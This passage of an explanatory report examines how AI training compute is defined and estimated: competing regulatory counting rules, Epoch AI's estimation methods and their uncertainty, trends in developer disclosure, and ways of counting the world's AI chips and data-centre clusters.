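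The exemption for public data exists because a developer may be unable to distinguish synthetic text from other text on the internet. As worded, it also seems to cover data that the developer generated and then published. The developer in the example could publish its 1.5 trillion tokens and lower the total to 8.4 × 10²⁴ without changing the model. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but they anticipate this problem and suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released shortly before starting work on the model, for example within six months.

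Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating text with a separate teacher model does neither. The developer can store that text and use it to train a different model, so Erben and colleagues treat it like any other dataset. They add that an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model generated them, and that the compute used per useful sample depends on how many samples the developer rejected. They also don't want the rules to favour companies that buy synthetic data over companies that make it. They concede that recital 111 of the EU AI Act suggests this compute should count.

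The searching that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, did during its practice games clearly counts towards its total, because the moves it found depended on how well it played at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that covered only parameter updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

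Deciding what to count is harder for language models. Erben and colleagues work through one of the later training stages of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In this stage, AllenAI had Tülu and several other models answer a set of prompts, had another model grade the answers, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to generate and grade the answers, because someone else could reuse the results. They count the training itself and the computation of a set of probabilities that only an earlier version of Tülu could produce. If AllenAI had instead generated similar answers during training, from the latest version of the model, generating them would have counted too. This hardly matters for Tülu, since the counted work came to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. But for a model trained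 with a lot of reinforcement learning, a developer might lower the total by generating answers in advance.

### Teachers, judges and inherited parameters

A student model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose the developer in the example trained the teacher on 10¹³ tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would add this to the student's total and get 7.1 × 10²⁵, more than eight times the figure without synthetic data. They argue that otherwise a developer could train a huge model, keep it private, and use it to make capable models that appear to have taken little compute. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of 6 million dollars leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model it partly learned from.

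Casper and colleagues wrote that the Commission counts the teacher's compute too, but they were describing a draft. The final version lets developers leave out the training of any parent model, so the loophole exists in the EU. Closing it would have a drawback, because a developer that distils ten students from one teacher would have to add the teacher's full compute to each student's total, even for a student small enough to run on a phone. Developers can't yet divide the teacher's compute fairly among the students because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably estimate how much a teacher's training compute improves a student.

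For distillation, their compromise is to count the compute used to run the teacher model but not the compute used to train it. This doesn't fit their test very well, because a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text are the same whichever student learns from them, so a developer could store and reuse them like any other synthetic data. They list distillation among the problems they haven't solved.

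The Commission exempts the compute used to train reward models but doesn't mention the compute used to run them. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would seem to include running reward models. This can take a lot of compute. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. Its developers used language models to judge answers that no simple program could check, and ran the generation, judging and training at the same time. Counting only the chips that updated the parameters would leave out the generation and judging.

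Thomson also got most of its training from an earlier model, Qwen3.5-397B, whose parameters anyone can download. Its developers estimate that their own final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. When a developer starts from existing parameters, the Commission counts the compute used to produce them, although separate rules determine when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties. Casper and colleagues would exclude that compute because everyone already had free access to Qwen. They add that regulators may want a special rule for open models that are already above a threshold.

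The rules differ even more when a developer combines several models. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into a mixture of experts. The total is 10²⁶ FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model and get 10²⁵ FLOP, because they think the combination mostly uses abilities its parts already had. They admit that developers could hide compute this way. If the developer averaged the ten models' parameters instead, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute of all ten, which makes their total ten times larger.

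### Experiments, safety work and permitted error

Only Casper and colleagues count failed experiments and abandoned versions. The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, and the Forum excludes discarded branches because they aren't explicitly part of the final model. Casper and colleagues admit that it is often unclear which model a piece of basic research belongs to.

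Casper and colleagues would exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold doesn't discourage that work. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require developers to justify each exemption in a report that regulators can audit.

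The rule sets also allow different amounts of error. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. In the example, a developer could include the synthetic data and still underestimate the total in good faith at 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the Commission's margin of the true 1.14 × 10²⁵. Two developers with identical models could therefore end up on opposite sides of the threshold even if they agreed on which computation counts.

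### Where the compute goes now

These choices mattered less when post-training used little compute. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 article that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Erben and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. They estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning.

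According to the Epoch AI article, compute for this kind of reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could soon take up most of the training compute in frontier models. But its growth has to slow down quickly, because if it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, it will catch up within about half a year, and after that it can't grow much faster than the total supply of chips. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from an analysts' newsletter, still described AI companies in January 2026 as "laser focused" on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. This supports the direction of the trend but doesn't show how far it has gone.

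*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports measurements for one set of language models, in which reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17 per cent of the total, not counting data that the developers generated in advance. Most of these hours went into generating answers, although generation should take only a quarter of the operations under the 8N formula. A likely reason is that chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training models.

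Reinforcement learning's share of operations is therefore probably well below 17 per cent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. At the middle of those ranges, 17 per cent of the hours would be a little under 10 per cent of the operations. The paper's appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 per cent, which would reduce the share to 3 or 4 per cent. A developer who applied the pre-training utilisation to all the hours would overstate the compute for reinforcement learning several times over.

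A regulator also cannot estimate a model's total compute by adding a standard percentage to its pre-training figure. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Larger models gained little from additional reinforcement learning, at least when success meant getting one right answer in 16 attempts. All these models were tiny by commercial standards, so the specific percentages are weak evidence about frontier models.

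There is less evidence on synthetic data. The clearest example is the figure of a quarter for phi-4, a model Epoch AI considers relatively extreme. In some cases the developer may not know how much compute was used to generate the data, because another company ran the teacher model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for distillation. To count that compute, MiniMax would have to estimate Claude's size, which Anthropic keeps secret.

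Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for a minority of what three companies spent on compute for research and development. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For the two Chinese companies, total spending comes from disclosures they made when they went public, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of a single video model, which may have been anywhere from 5 to 51 million dollars.

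If developers counted all this work, as Casper and colleagues recommend, their totals might rise four- to tenfold. FLOP would increase less than spending, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Developers would also have to divide the work among the models that benefited from it.

All four rule sets leave out the compute used to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that the share of OpenAI's compute used for this rose between 2024 and 2025, to about half. If final training runs still made up a tenth of research and development compute in 2025, they used about a twentieth of the company's compute.

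### The case against narrow rules, and for simple ones

The Epoch AI article argues that rules designed around pre-training miss much of what now makes models capable, partly because some operations add more capability than others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, scored 10 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The article also compares two OpenAI models on a set of difficult science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and the reasoning model o1 scored 77. That comparison is weaker evidence, because o1 also uses more compute on each answer and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o.

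The article's other criticism of training counts is that they often leave out distillation, synthetic data and reward models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. The criticism applies only partly to the EU, where developers must count post-training and private synthetic data, but the Commission exempts the training of teacher models and reward models. The article also notes that tools such as web search make a model more capable after training, and no definition of training compute can include this gain.

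Epoch AI's database uses a narrow definition that counts pre-training and post-training but excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Under this definition, the invented model would total 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who used the database to predict how many models the EU's threshold covers would leave this one out, even if every estimate in the database were exact.

Despite these criticisms, the article doesn't recommend giving up on compute. Developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear in the models that use the most compute. A rough total may be enough for a rule that only has to pick out models for closer review. Weighting operations by their value would require knowing how much each kind of training contributes, which depends on the quality of the model the developer applies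 it to.

Erben and colleagues add that developers need a stable definition. A company may plan a model years ahead, and a new rule for each new technique could change its legal position during a training run. Detailed rules also encourage developers to choose techniques that the rules don't count. Thresholds usually differ by factors of ten, so Erben and colleagues see little benefit in tracking every small contribution.

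This defence works for small omissions. It would justify ignoring the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, at 1 per cent, but not the teacher in the invented example, which took seven times as much compute as the student's total excluding synthetic data. A narrow count isn't always simpler, either. "Count everything" is easier to state than the Commission's list of exemptions, though harder to apply to research that several models share.

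The choice of boundary would matter less if developers reported compute separately for each stage. Casper and colleagues want developers to give regulators itemised reports, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* recommends reporting post-training costs stage by stage. A regulator could use the four lines of the invented model's table to calculate the total with or without synthetic data, and could change the definition later without asking for new measurements. But companies would have to disclose how they divide their compute between stages, and when Erben and colleagues wrote their study, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared this in detail.

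## Estimating the compute of models whose developers disclose little

Developers of closed models, whose parameters are private, rarely publish even a total for training compute, let alone a breakdown by stage. The figures in circulation come from outsiders, and many come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems from 1950 to the present. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, takes its training compute figures from this database, so an error in the database will usually appear in the report too.

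### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

When a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise, its researchers calculate the number of operations from the model's parameters and training data if they can, or from the chips, training time and utilisation. Some inputs may be guesses. For example, if the hardware for a Google model isn't stated, they may assume that Google used its current generation of chips that year. If they know too little for either formula, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. Some figures also draw on leaks, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*.

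Each entry has an uncertainty label. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90 per cent confidence intervals since June 2024. The last column of the table applies these intervals to a model estimated at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold.

| Label | True value lies within a factor of | Typical evidence | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Reported figures, or hardware details with only utilisation missing | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
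| Likely | 10 | Further gaps, such as an unknown number format | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Each model in the database has a single confidence label for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size. The label reflects the least certain of these values, ignoring any that are blank. A model with a well-founded compute figure can therefore get a poor label because someone guessed its parameter count, even though it would have got a better label if the researchers had left that field empty. Filtering the database by label is likely to exclude some good compute figures.

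The intervals are also hard to test. Checking whether nine in ten true values fall inside them requires knowing those values, which seldom become public for closed models.

### Working backwards from test scores

The method based on test scores estimates a model's training compute from its performance. Epoch AI collects the scores of models with known training compute on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model with unknown compute. To check the fit, the researchers hold out some of the scores and see whether the results remain reasonable. They also consider what is known about the chips the developer had.

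A simple version of the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where s is the share of questions answered correctly, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model gets half of them right, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives

x = m + (1/k) ln(s / (1 − s)).

Suppose m is 25 and k is 2. A model that scores 50 per cent gets an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that scores 80 per cent gets 4.9 × 10²⁵. In the middle of the curve, raising the score by two percentage points raises the estimate by 10 per cent, but raising it from 95 to 97 per cent raises the estimate by 85 per cent. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore almost useless for estimating their compute, and a few badly worded questions could change the estimate greatly. Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem.

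A larger problem is that the method assumes a model's ability depends only on compute. If a developer has better training techniques or data, its model scores higher for the same number of operations, and the curve overestimates the compute used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, that meant models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

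Scores also rise if a model has seen the test questions during training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which assesses how much AI companies disclose, found that none of 13 companies adequately reported the overlap between its training data and the tests, so outsiders can't correct the scores for it.

Epoch AI warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how performance depends on compute, because the results would partly reproduce the curve used to make the estimates.

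Benchmark scores are more useful for finding models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI used them to search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and had found 33 at a time when Google's Veo 2 was a recent video model. Image and video models have no standard benchmarks, so for those the researchers considered user preferences and how much compute the developer had. This kind of search can miss a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP if its results are mediocre.

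### GPT-4, one assumption at a time

Epoch AI classes its entry for GPT-4 as Speculative, because the compute figure relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the duration of training. Unconfirmed accounts from 2023 had OpenAI using about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100's peak with 16-bit numbers is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Assuming 95 days and 35 per cent utilisation,

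C = 25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is consistent with the figure of up to 3 × 10²⁵ in *Please Report Your Compute*. Suppose the numbers of chips and days could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 chips | 16,700 | 25,000 | 37,500 |
| Days | 63 | 95 | 143 |
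| Utilisation | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |

If all three inputs are wrong in the same direction, the answer is out by nearly a factor of four. Usually some errors would offset others. If the three are independent and each range is a 90 per cent interval, the combined factor comes from adding the squares of their logarithms:

√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.7)²) ≈ 0.78, and e^0.78 ≈ 2.2.

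The 90 per cent interval for the total would then run from 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

But the errors probably aren't independent. The chip count and the number of days come from the same sort of source, and a source who was describing a different run, or who included weeks of testing, would have got both wrong. The whole account might also be false, which the calculation doesn't cover. These are reasons to use a factor larger than 2.2. The Speculative label's full factor of 31 would give a range from 7 × 10²³, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 7 × 10²⁶, more than the estimate for Grok 4. That seems far too wide for GPT-4's compute, and since the label also covers parameters and data, it may mostly reflect how little anyone knows about those.

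People who reuse the figures can easily lose the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Models* explains that its graph marks Speculative models with a small question mark. Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's data on individual models to analyze energy and emissions, reports that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. It calls this an estimate, but five significant figures suggest a precision that no outside calculation could have.

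### What developers disclose

The best evidence on disclosure comes from Wan and colleagues, who scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of which concern compute. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used, and both met all nine. DeepSeek met four, including those for the hardware and duration of the final run. Meta and AI21 Labs met two each.

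Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each met one compute indicator, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Mistral met none. Nine companies met at least one compute indicator and nine named their compute provider, so the four that met only one must have disclosed the provider's name, which is of little use for estimating compute.

The two companies that disclosed everything, IBM and Writer, had small training budgets. IBM put the total cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer's model cost $7 to $8 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose the least about the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most compute.

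Disclosure has probably declined, but it is unclear by how much. The average overall score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, the latest score in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. However, Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators for the 2025 edition and made others stricter, so a company could have lost points without disclosing any less.

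Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Meta's paper on Llama 3 included enough detail to calculate the model's total training compute in two ways, but according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the company published no technical report for Llama 4. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its earlier promises. Companies have also become less willing to take part in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. According to the project's website (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30 per cent in 2025.

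These 13 companies are a small sample. The AI Index counts 95 notable models for 2025, 87 of them from industry. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. An outsider needs at least some of these figures to use either formula.

Compute is easier to estimate for open models because anyone can download one and count its parameters. The estimate also requires the amount of training data, which Wan and colleagues found was disclosed by four of the five developers of open models but only one of the eight developers of closed models, Writer. An outsider can therefore estimate the compute of an Alibaba or DeepSeek model fairly well, even though neither company discloses its total compute.

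### GPT-5 and the model before it

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Someone who knew only the order of release would have assumed that GPT-5 took more compute, probably far more, because each whole-numbered GPT until then had used about 100 times as much as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue the pattern. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether anyone would train a model with 10²⁷ operations by June 2027, and a GPT-5 that followed the pattern would have settled the question almost two years early.

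In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It gave no FLOP figure for either model and argued mainly by explaining why OpenAI would have chosen a smaller run.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, while requiring far less additional compute. If pre-training takes 100 units and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 to 103, whereas tripling pre-training raises it to 301.

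Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques could let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could still have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on a large model are slower and need more compute, and collecting good post-training data also takes time. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming.

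Separate evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was very large. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists its launch price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output, and suggests that the difference probably reflects its size. The page also quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that the company had to train it across several clusters because no single one was big enough, and that it was "aiming for another 10x jump". Prices are weak evidence because they depend on how much profit a company wants and don't show how much data the model was trained on. Tootoonchian's remark is stronger evidence because he worked on the system, though the 10x figure was an aim.

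The argument about GPT-5 shows that OpenAI could have built a better model with less compute and had reasons to do so, but it doesn't show that it did. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The cost figures are also inconsistent. The illustration uses $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5, but according to a footnote, its cost was probably only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. Transformer's article isn't independent support, because it credits the comparison to Epoch AI.

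Still, the conclusion is more secure than an estimate of either model's compute would be, because ranking two models only requires the difference between them to be larger than the error in comparing them. If GPT-4.5 took several times as much compute as GPT-5, an error of a factor of two in either estimate wouldn't change the order. Some errors also cancel out, since an outsider who overestimates OpenAI's utilisation will probably do so for both models.

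The GPT-5 case also shows how test scores can mislead. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so a curve fitted to models from before the reasoning techniques would have put its training compute above GPT-4.5's. If the tenfold saving is right, that estimate might have been about ten times too high.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 should not be taken as evidence that the company was using less compute overall. The 2024 figure depends on a guess about accounting. The Information, a news site, had reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of the cost of research hardware. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spreads the hardware cost over two years, which makes the full hardware cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI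 spreads it over four years, the total would be $7 billion, still less than the 2025 estimate.

The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI mentions that a larger model might generate data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 had generated training data for GPT-5, the rule that Casper and colleagues propose would add GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-5's total, so GPT-5 would by definition have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

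Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier trend and probably to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Testing that prediction requires an estimate of GPT-6's compute, because its version number is no better evidence of its compute than GPT-5's was.

### The weakest data are at the frontier

Studies of the average open model can use good data, but studies of the largest training runs have to rely on closed models, whose compute estimates have the widest error ranges. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The AI Index reports that American models appear to take more compute than Chinese ones, but that recent data can't fully confirm this because American developers haven't reported their figures.

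Small differences in compute between models are the hardest to detect when estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI says that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. But a factor of three is as large as the error range of an estimate rated Confident, and the estimate for GPT-4 is rated Speculative.

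Estimation errors also push the apparent record upwards. Suppose five companies each train a model with the same compute, and outsiders estimate each one with an independent error. The highest estimate will usually be too high, because the model that tops the list is likely to be one whose compute was overestimated. If the estimates are good to within a factor of three, the highest will typically be about 2.2 times the true value; if they are good to within a factor of ten, it will typically be about five times the true value. So if disclosure got worse and estimates went from Confident to Likely, the record would seem to more than double without anyone training a larger model. The effect would be smaller if estimators shared sources and assumptions, but their errors would then move all the estimates together.

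Missing data can make growth appear to have stalled. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and the AI Index attributes at least part of this to frontier developers no longer reporting them. Compute estimates could show a false plateau too. In mid-2026, the highest estimate on public record was still for Grok 4, a 2025 model. This could mean that nobody had trained a model with more compute since then, or that someone had but outsiders knew too little to estimate it.

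Small models are missing for a different reason. The database's "notable" models are those that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or mattered historically. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to qualify or to have public documentation. A count of notable models above a compute threshold will therefore fall further short of the true number as the frontier moves past it. Recent years are also incomplete because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. The AI Index counts fewer notable models for 2025 (95) than for 2024, but some of that decline may disappear in later editions.

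### Reasons for secrecy, and how little would help

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies which have invested heavily in compute may deliberately keep quiet about it because they see it as a competitive advantage, though they quote no developer saying so. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing training data. The companies that declined to take part in the index gave other reasons. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company with business customers, and a third that its staff were too busy.

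A rival would learn a lot from a model's parameter count and the size of its training data, so the competitive argument against disclosure is stronger for those figures than for total compute, which many combinations of the two could produce. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be a model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or one with twice the parameters and half the tokens. A rival that could guess the model's size from its price and speed would learn more from the total, and might work out how efficiently the developer trains. IBM's openness doesn't refute the argument, because a company with a $10 million model has less to lose from disclosure.

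Apart from forecasting and regulation, Sevilla and colleagues give two reasons to report compute. Other researchers need to know what resources repeating an experiment would take, and the public should be able to see which organisations can afford to train the largest models. They ask for a total in FLOP and write that training time and hardware alone are "not an acceptable substitute". NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, encourages authors to report compute but usually requires only the hardware and the training setup.

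Even that lower standard would greatly improve estimates for closed models. Under Epoch AI's rules, an estimate with known hardware, training time and number format counts as Confident even if utilisation is a guess. A developer that published the type and number of its chips, how long they ran and the number format could narrow the error in estimates of its training compute from a factor of 31 to a factor of 3, without revealing the model's size or anything about its data.

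## Counting the world's AI chips and data centres

A developer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips and constructs a building for them leaves public traces, even if it keeps its training runs secret. Chip companies report revenue to investors, owners announce new clusters, and cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Each of these traces supports a different way of estimating computing capacity, and that capacity limits how much training or inference anyone can do.

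### Dividing revenue by price

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database explains how it estimates sales for six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, Epoch starts with quarterly revenue from data-centre computing products and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, guided by executives' statements to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate how many were sold.

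The estimated count depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and its successor, the H200. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave actual sales totals outside China of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The estimates from Epoch AI's model were 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

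The Hopper result is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's figures. Epoch AI mentions no such adjustment for Blackwell, where its estimate is 15 per cent too low. The 6 million Blackwell GPUs on Huang's slide also needed interpreting, because Nvidia was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

Google's chips, called TPUs, had no market price in this period, because Google bought them from its design partner Broadcom for its own data centres. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom processors made up roughly 65 per cent of this, and Google probably bought about 90 per cent of those, so it spent around $12 billion. To get a price, Epoch AI adds up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells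 for

$5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

at a 60 per cent margin. The margin could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 65 per cent, which would put the price between $10,000 and $14,300. The number of chips would then be uncertain by a factor of 1.4 even if everything else were exact.

Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its Huawei estimates, and they disagree about the mix of models the company made. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B chip and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Cambricon's chips are easier to count because its annual report gives a total of 117,436 units sold in 2025. Subtracting about 7,200 small chips for other devices leaves about 110,000 of its data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590.

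Researchers convert these chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add them together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on peak 8-bit speed without sparsity, so Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s and the Siyuan 590 as 0.26. Epoch AI argues that the choice of number format usually doesn't matter, because most chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long. But published 16-bit figures would make the Siyuan 590 count as 0.35 of an H100, which would raise Cambricon's 2025 total from about 29,000 H100-equivalents to 38,000.

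Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in the database run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate. Epoch AI thinks chips from the designers it leaves out provide less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Meta, for example, has installed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

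### From chips sold to chips in use

Epoch AI counts chips on delivery and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired. Retirements make little difference while sales grow so fast, but they would matter more if sales levelled off. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that the year added 2.7 times as much capacity as 2024 had. If the stock at the start of 2025 was one unit, then 2025 added two units, 2024 had added about 0.74, and chips sold before 2024 account for the remaining 0.26, or 9 per cent of the three units at the end of 2025. Scrapping all those older chips would change the total by less than the uncertainty in prices.

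Installation delays have a larger effect. If the stock triples every year, today's stock is about 1.3 times that of three months ago and 1.7 times that of six months ago. This accounts for the gap between the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and the 12 to 16 million in operation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it was down to weeks. However, Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, so the wait between sale and use can be longer than the installation time.

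### A census of clusters

Sales figures don't show where the chips went or how many of them work together. To try to find out, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed individual clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI's records of notable models, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and start date. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when it began operating. They found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025.

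Pilz and colleagues estimate that this census covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The Top500 depends on voluntary submissions, and companies have little reason to announce every cluster. Google's clusters are especially hard to find because it uses most of its TPUs internally and rarely publicises them. The census also includes only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs, so some of the missing clusters are large.

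Poor coverage may distort growth rates less than totals, as long as the dataset includes about the same share of clusters over time. Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips per system and the speed per chip each contributed a factor of 1.6. Each year, hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 and power needs doubled.

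The narrow interval doesn't include the uncertainty about where the trend should start. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100 chips. Its peak 16-bit performance was 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. (A footnote in the paper gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹, apparently a misprint.) By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This is a 57-fold increase in a little over six years, or about 1.9 times a year, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year would have produced a nearly 300-fold increase.

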